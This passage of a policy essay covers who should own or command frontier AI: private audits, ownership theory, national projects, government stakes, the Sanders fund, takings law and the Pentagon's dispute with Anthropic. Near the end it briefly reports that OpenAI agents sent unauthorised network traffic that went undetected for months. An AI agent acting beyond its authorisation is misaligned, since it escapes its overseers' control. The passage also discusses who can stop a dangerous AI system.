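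It also mattered whether someone else might check the work. Auditors in Gujarat knew that an engineer might repeat their measurements the next month. But the FAA had too few people to repeat much of the work of Boeing's engineers, and investors did not discover that the mortgage ratings were wrong until homeowners stopped paying.

The successful cases also had a public authority that could close a plant. The experiment in Gujarat improved audits without making the regulator tougher, but factory owners would have had little reason to worry about the audits if no regulator had been reading them. Private oversight can replace most of the inspectors, and probably improve on them, but none of these industries shows it replacing the state's power to stop a dangerous firm. The boiler insurers come closest, but they insured against explosions that were easy to see and caused damage they could afford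 to cover.

The auditors that AI companies hire this December will start without most of these advantages. The companies could supply the first without waiting for Congress, by paying into a common fund and letting someone else assign auditors from an agreed list. They could easily afford it, since six thorough audits would cost $120 million a year even at $20 million each. The shortage of qualified people is a bigger obstacle than money. Only a handful of organisations can examine a frontier model in depth, and several of them depend on the developers for access or income, so a random draw would often pick an auditor with ties to the company. The federal testing office could repeat a sample of the auditors' tests if it had more staff, but the power to act on a bad result would require a statute.

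## Should the state own AI companies or command the use of their systems?

A government that owned an AI company could order its managers to stop a dangerous model, without needing a new statute for each case. In 2026, American politicians with very different views wanted the government to take shares in the leading companies, while the Pentagon tried to overrule one company's limits on military use of its models. Economists have a theory about when a government should run something itself and when it should buy from private firms, and it helps with both disputes.

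### When public provision beats private

Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Proper Scope of Government*, begin with the limits of contracts. A government that hires a company to run a prison can specify the number of beds, but it can't describe what a guard should do in every fight. Economists call such a contract incomplete. Whoever owns the prison decides what the contract leaves open. If the contract could cover everything, ownership wouldn't matter, because a contractor and a public employee would have to provide the same service.

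Suppose a prison manager could put $6 million worth of effort into a cost-cutting idea, such as using less-trained guards, that saves $10 million but does $7 million of damage to quality. Society would lose $3 million. A private owner keeps the savings and doesn't bear the damage, so it gains $4 million and pursues the idea. A public manager needs approval from the government, which counts the damage. Subtracting the damage from the savings leaves only $3 million for the two of them to share, which is less than the manager's effort is worth, so the manager doesn't pursue it.

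Now suppose an idea for improving quality costs $4 million in effort to develop and is worth $9 million. A private owner has to persuade the government to pay for the improvement. If they split its value equally, the owner gets $4.5 million, which is enough to justify the effort. A public manager has less bargaining power, because the government could hire somebody else to carry out part of the idea. If the government could get half the value that way, the manager can bargain only over the other half and gets $2.25 million. That is less than the effort costs, so the manager doesn't develop the idea, and society misses a gain of $5 million.

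In this example, private ownership leaves society $2 million better off than public ownership. If the cost-cutting did $10 million of damage instead of $7 million, private ownership would leave society $1 million worse off.

The general model replaces these single ideas with effort that the manager can raise or lower. Let c′, b′ and β′ be the amounts that one more dollar of effort adds to savings, damage and the value of improvements. Let λ, between 0 and 1, be the share of an idea's value that the government can't get without the person who thought of it.

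| | Cost-cutting continues until | Work on quality continues until |
|---|---|---|
| Best for society | c′ − b′ = 1 | β′ = 1 |
| Private owner | c′ = 1 | β′/2 = 1 |
| Public manager | λ(c′ − b′)/2 = 1 | λβ′/2 = 1 |

In the model, a private owner cuts costs too much because it ignores the resulting loss of quality. A public manager invests too little in both cutting costs and improving quality, especially when the manager keeps only a small share of the gains. Private provision is therefore always cheaper in the model, but its quality can be higher or lower than that of public provision.

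Hart and colleagues conclude that governments should buy weapons and rubbish collection from private firms. They favour public provision of foreign policy, policing and the armed forces, and, somewhat less confidently, of prisons.

### What the model implies for AI

| Condition | Frontier AI | What it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Cost-cutting does damage that a contract can't rule out | Nobody can fully specify safe behaviour, and skipping tests saves time and money | Public ownership |
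| Improvements are very valuable | Models get much better every few months | Private ownership |
| Customers can judge quality and switch | They can judge useful code, but not the danger to strangers | Private ownership for usefulness only |
| Staff are hard to replace | Top researchers are | Public ownership is less of a handicap |
| Officials sell contracts for bribes | Varies by government | Public ownership |
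| Officials use public bodies to reward supporters | Varies by government | Private ownership |

The model does not clearly favour state or private ownership of AI companies, because the danger of cutting corners and the value of new ideas are both large. Hart and colleagues favour private suppliers even for weapons, which are also dangerous, because a contract can specify how a weapon must perform. They also note that regulation works like an incomplete contract. Better tests of AI models would let governments specify more of what they want in both contracts and regulation, which would weaken the case for owning the companies.

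The row on staff probably makes public ownership look better than it would be in practice. In the model, an irreplaceable public manager can bargain for a share of an idea's value, but civil service pay scales seldom allow that, and a researcher can leave for a private rival.

The basic model also assumes that the government cares about the damage, but a government racing a foreign rival might care more about speed. In 1986 NASA, a public agency, launched the space shuttle *Challenger* after a contractor's engineers had warned that cold weather could make its seals fail.

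### Four designs for a national or shared project

| Design | Who owns it | Main attraction | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan-style project | One government | Secrecy and direct control | Few people can object |
| Allied partnership | Several governments and companies | Shared cost and oversight | Slow to negotiate |
| Public option | A public body, beside private firms | An alternative that users can choose | Hard to keep near the frontier |
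| Open global investment | Shareholders worldwide | Uses existing property law | Governments must promise not to seize it |

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, cost about $2 billion, or very roughly $35 billion in today's money. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together now spend that much on capital about every two weeks. A state-run AI project would therefore almost certainly have to take over the companies' computers and staff, or hire the companies as contractors, as the Army hired DuPont to build and run its plutonium plant.

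Secrecy would help protect the project from spies, but it would also hide the project from the country's own legislators. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, points out that only a handful of congressional leaders knew the Manhattan Project existed, and that Vice President Truman learned of it only after President Roosevelt died.

An allied project would at least let several governments watch each other. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes that the United States, its allies and the companies train frontier models together at heavily guarded sites. The joint project would start as a pilot, get more money if it worked, and eventually absorb the remaining projects. Countries would join partly to get access to advanced chips. Belfield expects that by 2030 one training run could need five gigawatts,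 enough to power a city of a million people, and that reaching that scale would cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

In 2024, the cost was a good reason to pool money, but the companies have since raised that much themselves. The argument that an allied project would be more legitimate than an American one still holds. But Belfield concedes that building such institutions may take years or decades. The export order of June 2026 also cut off allies along with everyone else abroad, which can't have made them more willing to depend on Washington.

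A public option is much less ambitious. Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*, want governments to build their own models and offer them alongside private ones. (Nathan Sanders is a data scientist, not the senator.) Their example is Apertus, a model from Swiss universities and a public supercomputing centre. They admit it doesn't seriously compete with the best models on performance, but rate it far ahead on openness and respect for copyright.

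The Tennessee Valley Authority is an older precedent for public ownership. Fortune (2026) reports that only about 10% of rural Americans had electricity in the 1930s, largely because private utilities didn't find them profitable enough. When the federal government set up the authority to supply power, private companies sued repeatedly and built "spite lines" to block local cooperatives. The authority served people whom the market had left out, but AI companies already offer free chatbots to anyone with a phone. A public model would therefore need another purpose, such as giving schools, courts and researchers a system that they can inspect. It would do little for safety at the frontier, because researchers can't learn from a weaker public model what precautions a stronger private one needs.

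Bostrom would keep AI companies private but spread their ownership around the world. People and governments everywhere could buy shares, perhaps up to 20% for any one country, and some shares could carry more votes than others. A company's host government would still regulate it and could block unsafe products, but would promise not to nationalise it or impose confiscatory taxes. The company would also place some data centres abroad to make seizure harder. Foreign rivals would then have a reason to invest in the company instead of racing against it.

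Bostrom argues that an American state project would be more unequal than shareholder ownership, even though shareholder ownership might sound like rule by the rich. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and close to 1 when one person has everything. Share ownership worldwide has a coefficient of perhaps 0.90 to 0.92. If every American had an equal stake in a national project and the other 95.8% of humanity had none, the coefficient would be about 0.96.

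The comparison usefully shows that a national project excludes most people, but it equates money with influence. An ordinary American could vote against a government that misused a national project, while someone with three shares in an AI company has almost no say. Bostrom's data centres abroad would also conflict with the highest security level, which keeps a model's weights inside a few guarded buildings. His plan depends most of all on governments keeping their promises for decades, and in 2026 the American government was moving away from that.

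### Control without ownership

In 2024, AI governance researchers Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke coined the term "soft nationalization" to describe a government gradually gaining control over AI companies without taking them over. They argued that the US government would care mostly about national security, could achieve its goals by combining smaller powers, and would turn to full ownership only as a last resort.

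They sorted these powers, which they called levers, into four groups:

- *Management.* Officials monitor a company's work, join its decisions or give it government projects.
- *Operations.* Officials limit what a company develops, who its customers are, how they use its models, or how much computing it gets.
- *Security.* Officials vet staff, restrict what researchers may publish, or set rules for containing models.
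- *Money.* The government buys shares, limits profits or sets special taxes.

The US government has since used several of these. In June it used export controls to restrict Anthropic's customers. It also lets Nvidia and AMD sell chips to China in return for part of the revenue. CSIS's *Understanding Federal Equity Investments in Strategic Companies* compares that revenue to the profit from a shareholding. No one voted on a plan to control the AI industry, and each measure had its own justification, so the prediction has held up well so far.

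It is less certain that the process will stop short of ownership. Cheng and Katzke thought takeovers unlikely because they would be expensive, legally difficult and contrary to American habits. But those habits have already changed, and a president who believed that a rival was weeks away from a decisive weapon might order a takeover anyway.

### The government as shareholder

By July 30, 2026, the second Trump administration had announced 39 deals involving ownership, worth $27.7 billion, including one for 10% of the chip maker Intel, according to *Washington's Growing Portfolio* (Hillman, 2026). CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* gives the total number of companies as of December 1 and cites a report that Trump had raised the idea of investing in Nvidia. A 1% stake in Nvidia, which is worth roughly $5 trillion, would cost about $50 billion, nearly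 twice the total of the first 39 deals. Gary Hufbauer, a former Treasury official quoted in Washington Examiner's *Unusual government interventions into the private sector under Trump*, said the main precedent was federal control of industry during the Second World War.

These plans began to include AI developers in the summer. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) attributed the president's interest more to profit than to populism, and calculated that 2% of a $3 trillion company would be worth $60 billion. OpenAI reportedly discussed giving the government 5% of its shares (Abdullahi, *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*, 2026). Anthropic and the White House had not discussed a stake as of early July, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026).

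Senator Bernie Sanders's American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would make the largest AI companies pay a one-time tax of half their equity (Avi-Yonah, *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?*, 2026). The tax would apply to any company with at least $200 million a year in AI revenue, and seven commissioners, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would run the fund (Axios, *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan*, 2026). The government would use its votes and board seats to block harmful decisions. *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (Roll Call, 2026) describes plans to pay citizens and fund housing and other needs.

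Sanders expects a fund of nearly $7 trillion that pays out hundreds of billions of dollars a year, according to *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership of AI* (Cappelletti, 2026). Paying out 4% a year would give each American about $800. But the fund would hold half of the companies' equity, so the companies would have to be worth $14 trillion. That is far more than OpenAI and Anthropic are worth together, so most of the fund would have to come from larger companies such as Google and Microsoft. Fast-growing companies pay small dividends or none, so the fund would probably have to sell shares to make its payments. Each sale would reduce the public control that the bill is meant to provide.

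*How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* (Wilkins and Tucker, 2026) defends public stakes on both civic and financial grounds. Sanders and Schneier share the senator's aims but would tax the companies and build a public model instead of taking shares.

In August the same two writers went further in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026). They argued that the companies might never make a lasting profit, because models are expensive to train, go out of date within months and face free competitors. They proposed that if investors gave up on the companies, the government should turn the companies' research into national laboratories and run their computers like a water utility. Researchers would get civil service pay, and those who objected could leave.

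This fits better with their June essay than it seems. A government that owns half the shares still profits when the company puts growth before safety, whereas a national laboratory has no share price. Buying a failed company also avoids most of the legal trouble of seizing a successful one. In 2009 the US government took about 60% of General Motors during its bankruptcy. It sold its last shares four years later, having lost about $10 billion overall.

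The state might be able to buy the shares cheaply, but computing would still be expensive. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that Anthropic had agreed to computing deals worth up to $517 billion by August. Bankruptcy would let a new owner escape many of these deals, but a laboratory without the computing couldn't stay at the frontier. If some private companies survived, the researchers the laboratory most needed would also be the most likely to leave. The plan makes more sense as a way to rescue useful services after a crash than as a way to lead the field.

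### Innovation and the danger of backing one company

R Street's *The Sanders AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Is a Death Sentence* argues that the bill would end American technology leadership. Investors would reasonably expect a government that had taken half of a company once to do it again, and would put less money into the next company, even though in theory a single, unexpected tax can't discourage work already done.

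The threshold could do as much harm. French firms avoided hiring a fiftieth employee because they would then have been required to have some committees and a small budget for them. If the Sanders tax also applied to companies that reached $200 million later, the owners of a startup worth $4 billion would lose $2 billion of equity when it reached the threshold. The startup would have a strong reason to stop growing, move abroad or sell itself to a larger company that had already paid. A tax that rose gradually with size would reduce this problem, but not the fear of a second tax.

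A small stake has a different drawback. In *Government Ownership Isn't the Answer to AI Anxiety*, from the Cato Institute, Huddleston and DeHaven (2026) compare AI in 2026 to the internet in 1996 and ask what would have happened if the government had invested in Yahoo or MySpace as national champions. Officials who had put public money into one company would find it hard to let a newcomer destroy it.

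### Shareholder, regulator and customer

A government that owns shares in a company it regulates loses money whenever it enforces a rule that hurts the company. Huddleston and DeHaven expect such a government to regulate the company leniently and favour it in public contracts. Sanders and Schneier make the same objection from the left, citing Norway, where they say oil wealth has held back climate policy. The example is an inexact fit, because Norway's wealth fund invests only abroad and the state holds its two-thirds stake in the oil company Equinor separately. But it still illustrates their point about a government that depends on an industry's profits.

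Supporters of public stakes can fairly reply that the federal government already gains when AI companies do well, because it takes 21% of corporate profits in tax. A 5% stake would raise its claim on profits to about 25%, and a 50% stake to about 60%. A small stake would therefore add little to the government's financial interest in the industry as a whole, but it would give the government a reason to favor one company over another. The tax applies equally to OpenAI and its rivals, while a stake in OpenAI pays more when OpenAI beats them. Holding the same percentage of every frontier developer would remove most of that bias. Holding nonvoting shares would not, because they pay as much as voting shares.

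State ownership could also affect what people can say and read. Huddleston and DeHaven worry that a government with board seats could limit criticism of itself in a model's answers, or read users' conversations without the legal steps it would otherwise need. Public ownership needn't lead to censorship, since publicly owned broadcasters in several democracies criticise their governments, but those broadcasters depend on rules that stop ministers from interfering with editors. Sanders's seven commissioners are meant to provide similar protection, but the president might be able to dismiss them, as with members of other independent bodies.

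### Would owners have to be paid?

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution bars the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. In *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026), law professor Ilya Somin argues that seizing half a company's stock plainly violates this rule, even if Congress calls it a tax.

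LPE Project's *What a Tax on AI Can Teach the Left* replies that a tax doesn't have to be paid in money. In 1929 the Supreme Court let Maryland require oyster packers to pay a tax in shells, which the state used to restore the oyster beds. An AI company could similarly pay in newly issued shares.

A later case makes that precedent less helpful. In 2015 the Supreme Court held that the government had to compensate farmers when it made them set aside part of their raisin crop. The Court distinguished the oyster case partly because wild oysters had belonged to the state, while raisins belong to their growers. Sanders's claim that AI comes from humanity's shared knowledge is in effect an argument that models are more like oysters. The International Center for Law & Economics' *The Fatal Conceit Gets a GPU Cluster* disputes the idea that training on public data gives the public a claim on the resulting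 profits. People who write textbooks or open businesses also use shared knowledge, so the claim is hard to confine to AI. Somin seems more likely to win in the present Court, although neither case involved company shares.

If the state must pay owners, fully nationalising two companies worth $1 trillion each would cost about as much as everything Congress funds through its yearly spending bills, including the armed forces. The constitutional rule on compensation can also affect much milder measures. In *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*, Musser (2026) warns that forcing developers to publish trade secrets could violate the rule, which is one reason to have them send sensitive details to a government office instead.

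### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In early 2026 the US government tried to control how an AI model could be used without owning the company that made it. Anthropic had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, and its terms ruled out using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that choose and attack targets without human involvement. In January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to require AI suppliers to allow any lawful use. Anthropic refused to drop its two limits.

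In late February Hegseth gave Anthropic a few days to agree. He threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president make companies accept defence orders and put them ahead of other work. He also threatened to designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might let an enemy sabotage or spy on military systems. Anthropic's Dario Amodei pointed out that the threats contradicted each other, since the first implied that Claude was essential to national security and the second that it was a danger.

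The government didn't use the Defense Production Act, and it isn't clear that the act would have worked. Making a company deliver its ordinary product sooner is a familiar use of the law, but making it retrain a model to do things it had refused to sell would be closer to ordering a new product. The Supreme Court is also wary of presidents who take over industry without clear authority from Congress. In 1952 it ruled against President Truman's seizure of the steel mills during the Korean War.

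Instead, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products but gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out, and Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon the same night. It said its contract ruled out the same two uses, though the terms relied largely on existing law to define the limits.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two laws with different procedures. In August a federal court in California threw out one designation as unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other, two to one. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, as The Next Web (2026) reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*. The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November, according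 to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

### Who may limit military use?

The government's best argument is that voters choose the people who command the armed forces, and the public doesn't elect Anthropic's board. Congress and the courts already limit what the military may do, so a supplier that adds its own limits is making war policy without answering to the public. A commander also can't stop mid-operation to check whether a company's terms allow the next step.

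The model of incomplete contracts supports part of this. Hart and colleagues imagine a private company that owns a country's nuclear weapons and threatens to withhold them in an emergency unless it gets a huge payment. Nobody accused Anthropic of wanting more money, but the problem of dependence is similar. The air force can fly a plane it has bought even if it quarrels with the manufacturer, but a supplier keeps much more power over an AI model that needs constant updates or runs on the supplier's computers. The majority in Washington accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk.

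Yet that reasoning would apply to any AI company that updates its models, including OpenAI, so it doesn't justify singling out the company that asked for limits. The Pentagon could address the concern through how it buys AI, by paying for a copy of the model to run on its own computers, with a guaranteed period of support.

One argument for Anthropic's side is that freedom of contract normally lets a company decide what to sell. Another is that its engineers know better than a general how often a model misidentifies a target. Existing law may also be too weak to serve as the only limit on government use of AI. American agencies can buy people's location records from data brokers without a warrant. A few analysts could never read all of those records, but an AI system could legally combine them into a detailed account of millions of people's lives. Pentagon policy requires appropriate human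 judgement over the use of force by autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon can change that policy itself.

Huddleston and DeHaven think the government should simply have cancelled the contract and chosen another supplier. That seems right, because the Pentagon had no duty to buy a product with conditions it disliked, and OpenAI's quick agreement shows that it had alternatives. Punishing Anthropic as a security risk went well beyond refusing to buy, and it gave every other supplier reason to fear that they might be punished for objecting.

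A statute on surveillance and autonomous weapons would be a better permanent answer than contract terms or a change of supplier, because it would bind the Pentagon whichever company it used, and voters could get it changed. If the limits depend on the companies, one company's refusal to help with mass surveillance does not prevent it when three others agree, and if all four refuse, a few executives have decided a question of national policy. Contract terms are a poor substitute for a statute, but they are worth having until Congress passes one.

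### Checks on governments and on companies

| Check | On a government | On a company |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the leaders | Elections every few years | A vote of the board or shareholders, unless insiders control it |
| Leaving | Moving abroad | Switching to a competitor |
| Courts | Constitutional rights, though judges often defer on security | Contract, liability and antitrust law |
| Inspection | Legislators and journalists, limited by official secrets | Regulators and auditors, limited by trade secrets |
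| Refusal by staff | Officials and soldiers can resign or disobey | Engineers can resign or protest |

Governments face more formal checks than companies do, and need them because governments can imprison people. Those checks can be slow. The California court temporarily blocked Anthropic's designation within weeks but took about five months to rule fully on it, and developers often release a new model in less time than that. Companies face competition every day, but they lose business only over things their customers notice.

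Rosenbacke and colleagues propose testing an organisation by asking who inside it can stop a dangerous system, who outside it can, and what happens when AI builds new AI faster than people can check it. A good answer names a person and describes a stop that somebody has used or tested. They find that most laboratories let outsiders ask, warn or publish, but not stop anything. Their account of OpenAI also shows that the authority to stop a system is useless if nobody detects the problem. OpenAI's engineers saw some of their agents' unauthorised traffic in May 2026, but understood what it meant only after an audit in July.

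The same questions are just as awkward for a government. In June the Commerce Department showed that it could stop Anthropic's models, so one outsider has that power over companies. It is much harder to say who could have stopped the Commerce Department that week. A secret national project would be even harder to stop, because courts, legislators and journalists might not know about it.

AI could weaken the last check in the table for both. A president who wants to spy on opponents today needs thousands of people to help, and some will refuse or talk to a reporter. A company's owners depend on their engineers in the same way. Bostrom warns that AI able to automate intelligence, propaganda, policing and military work could make coups easier. Once software does that work, the limits on what it will do partly replace the refusals of officials and soldiers. A company or government that set those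 limits alone could serve its own ends. If the owner, regulator and military customer are separate, at least three parties have to agree before the limits are removed. If the administration took a stake in OpenAI while still deciding when its models are released and buying them for the Pentagon, one president could fill all three roles.
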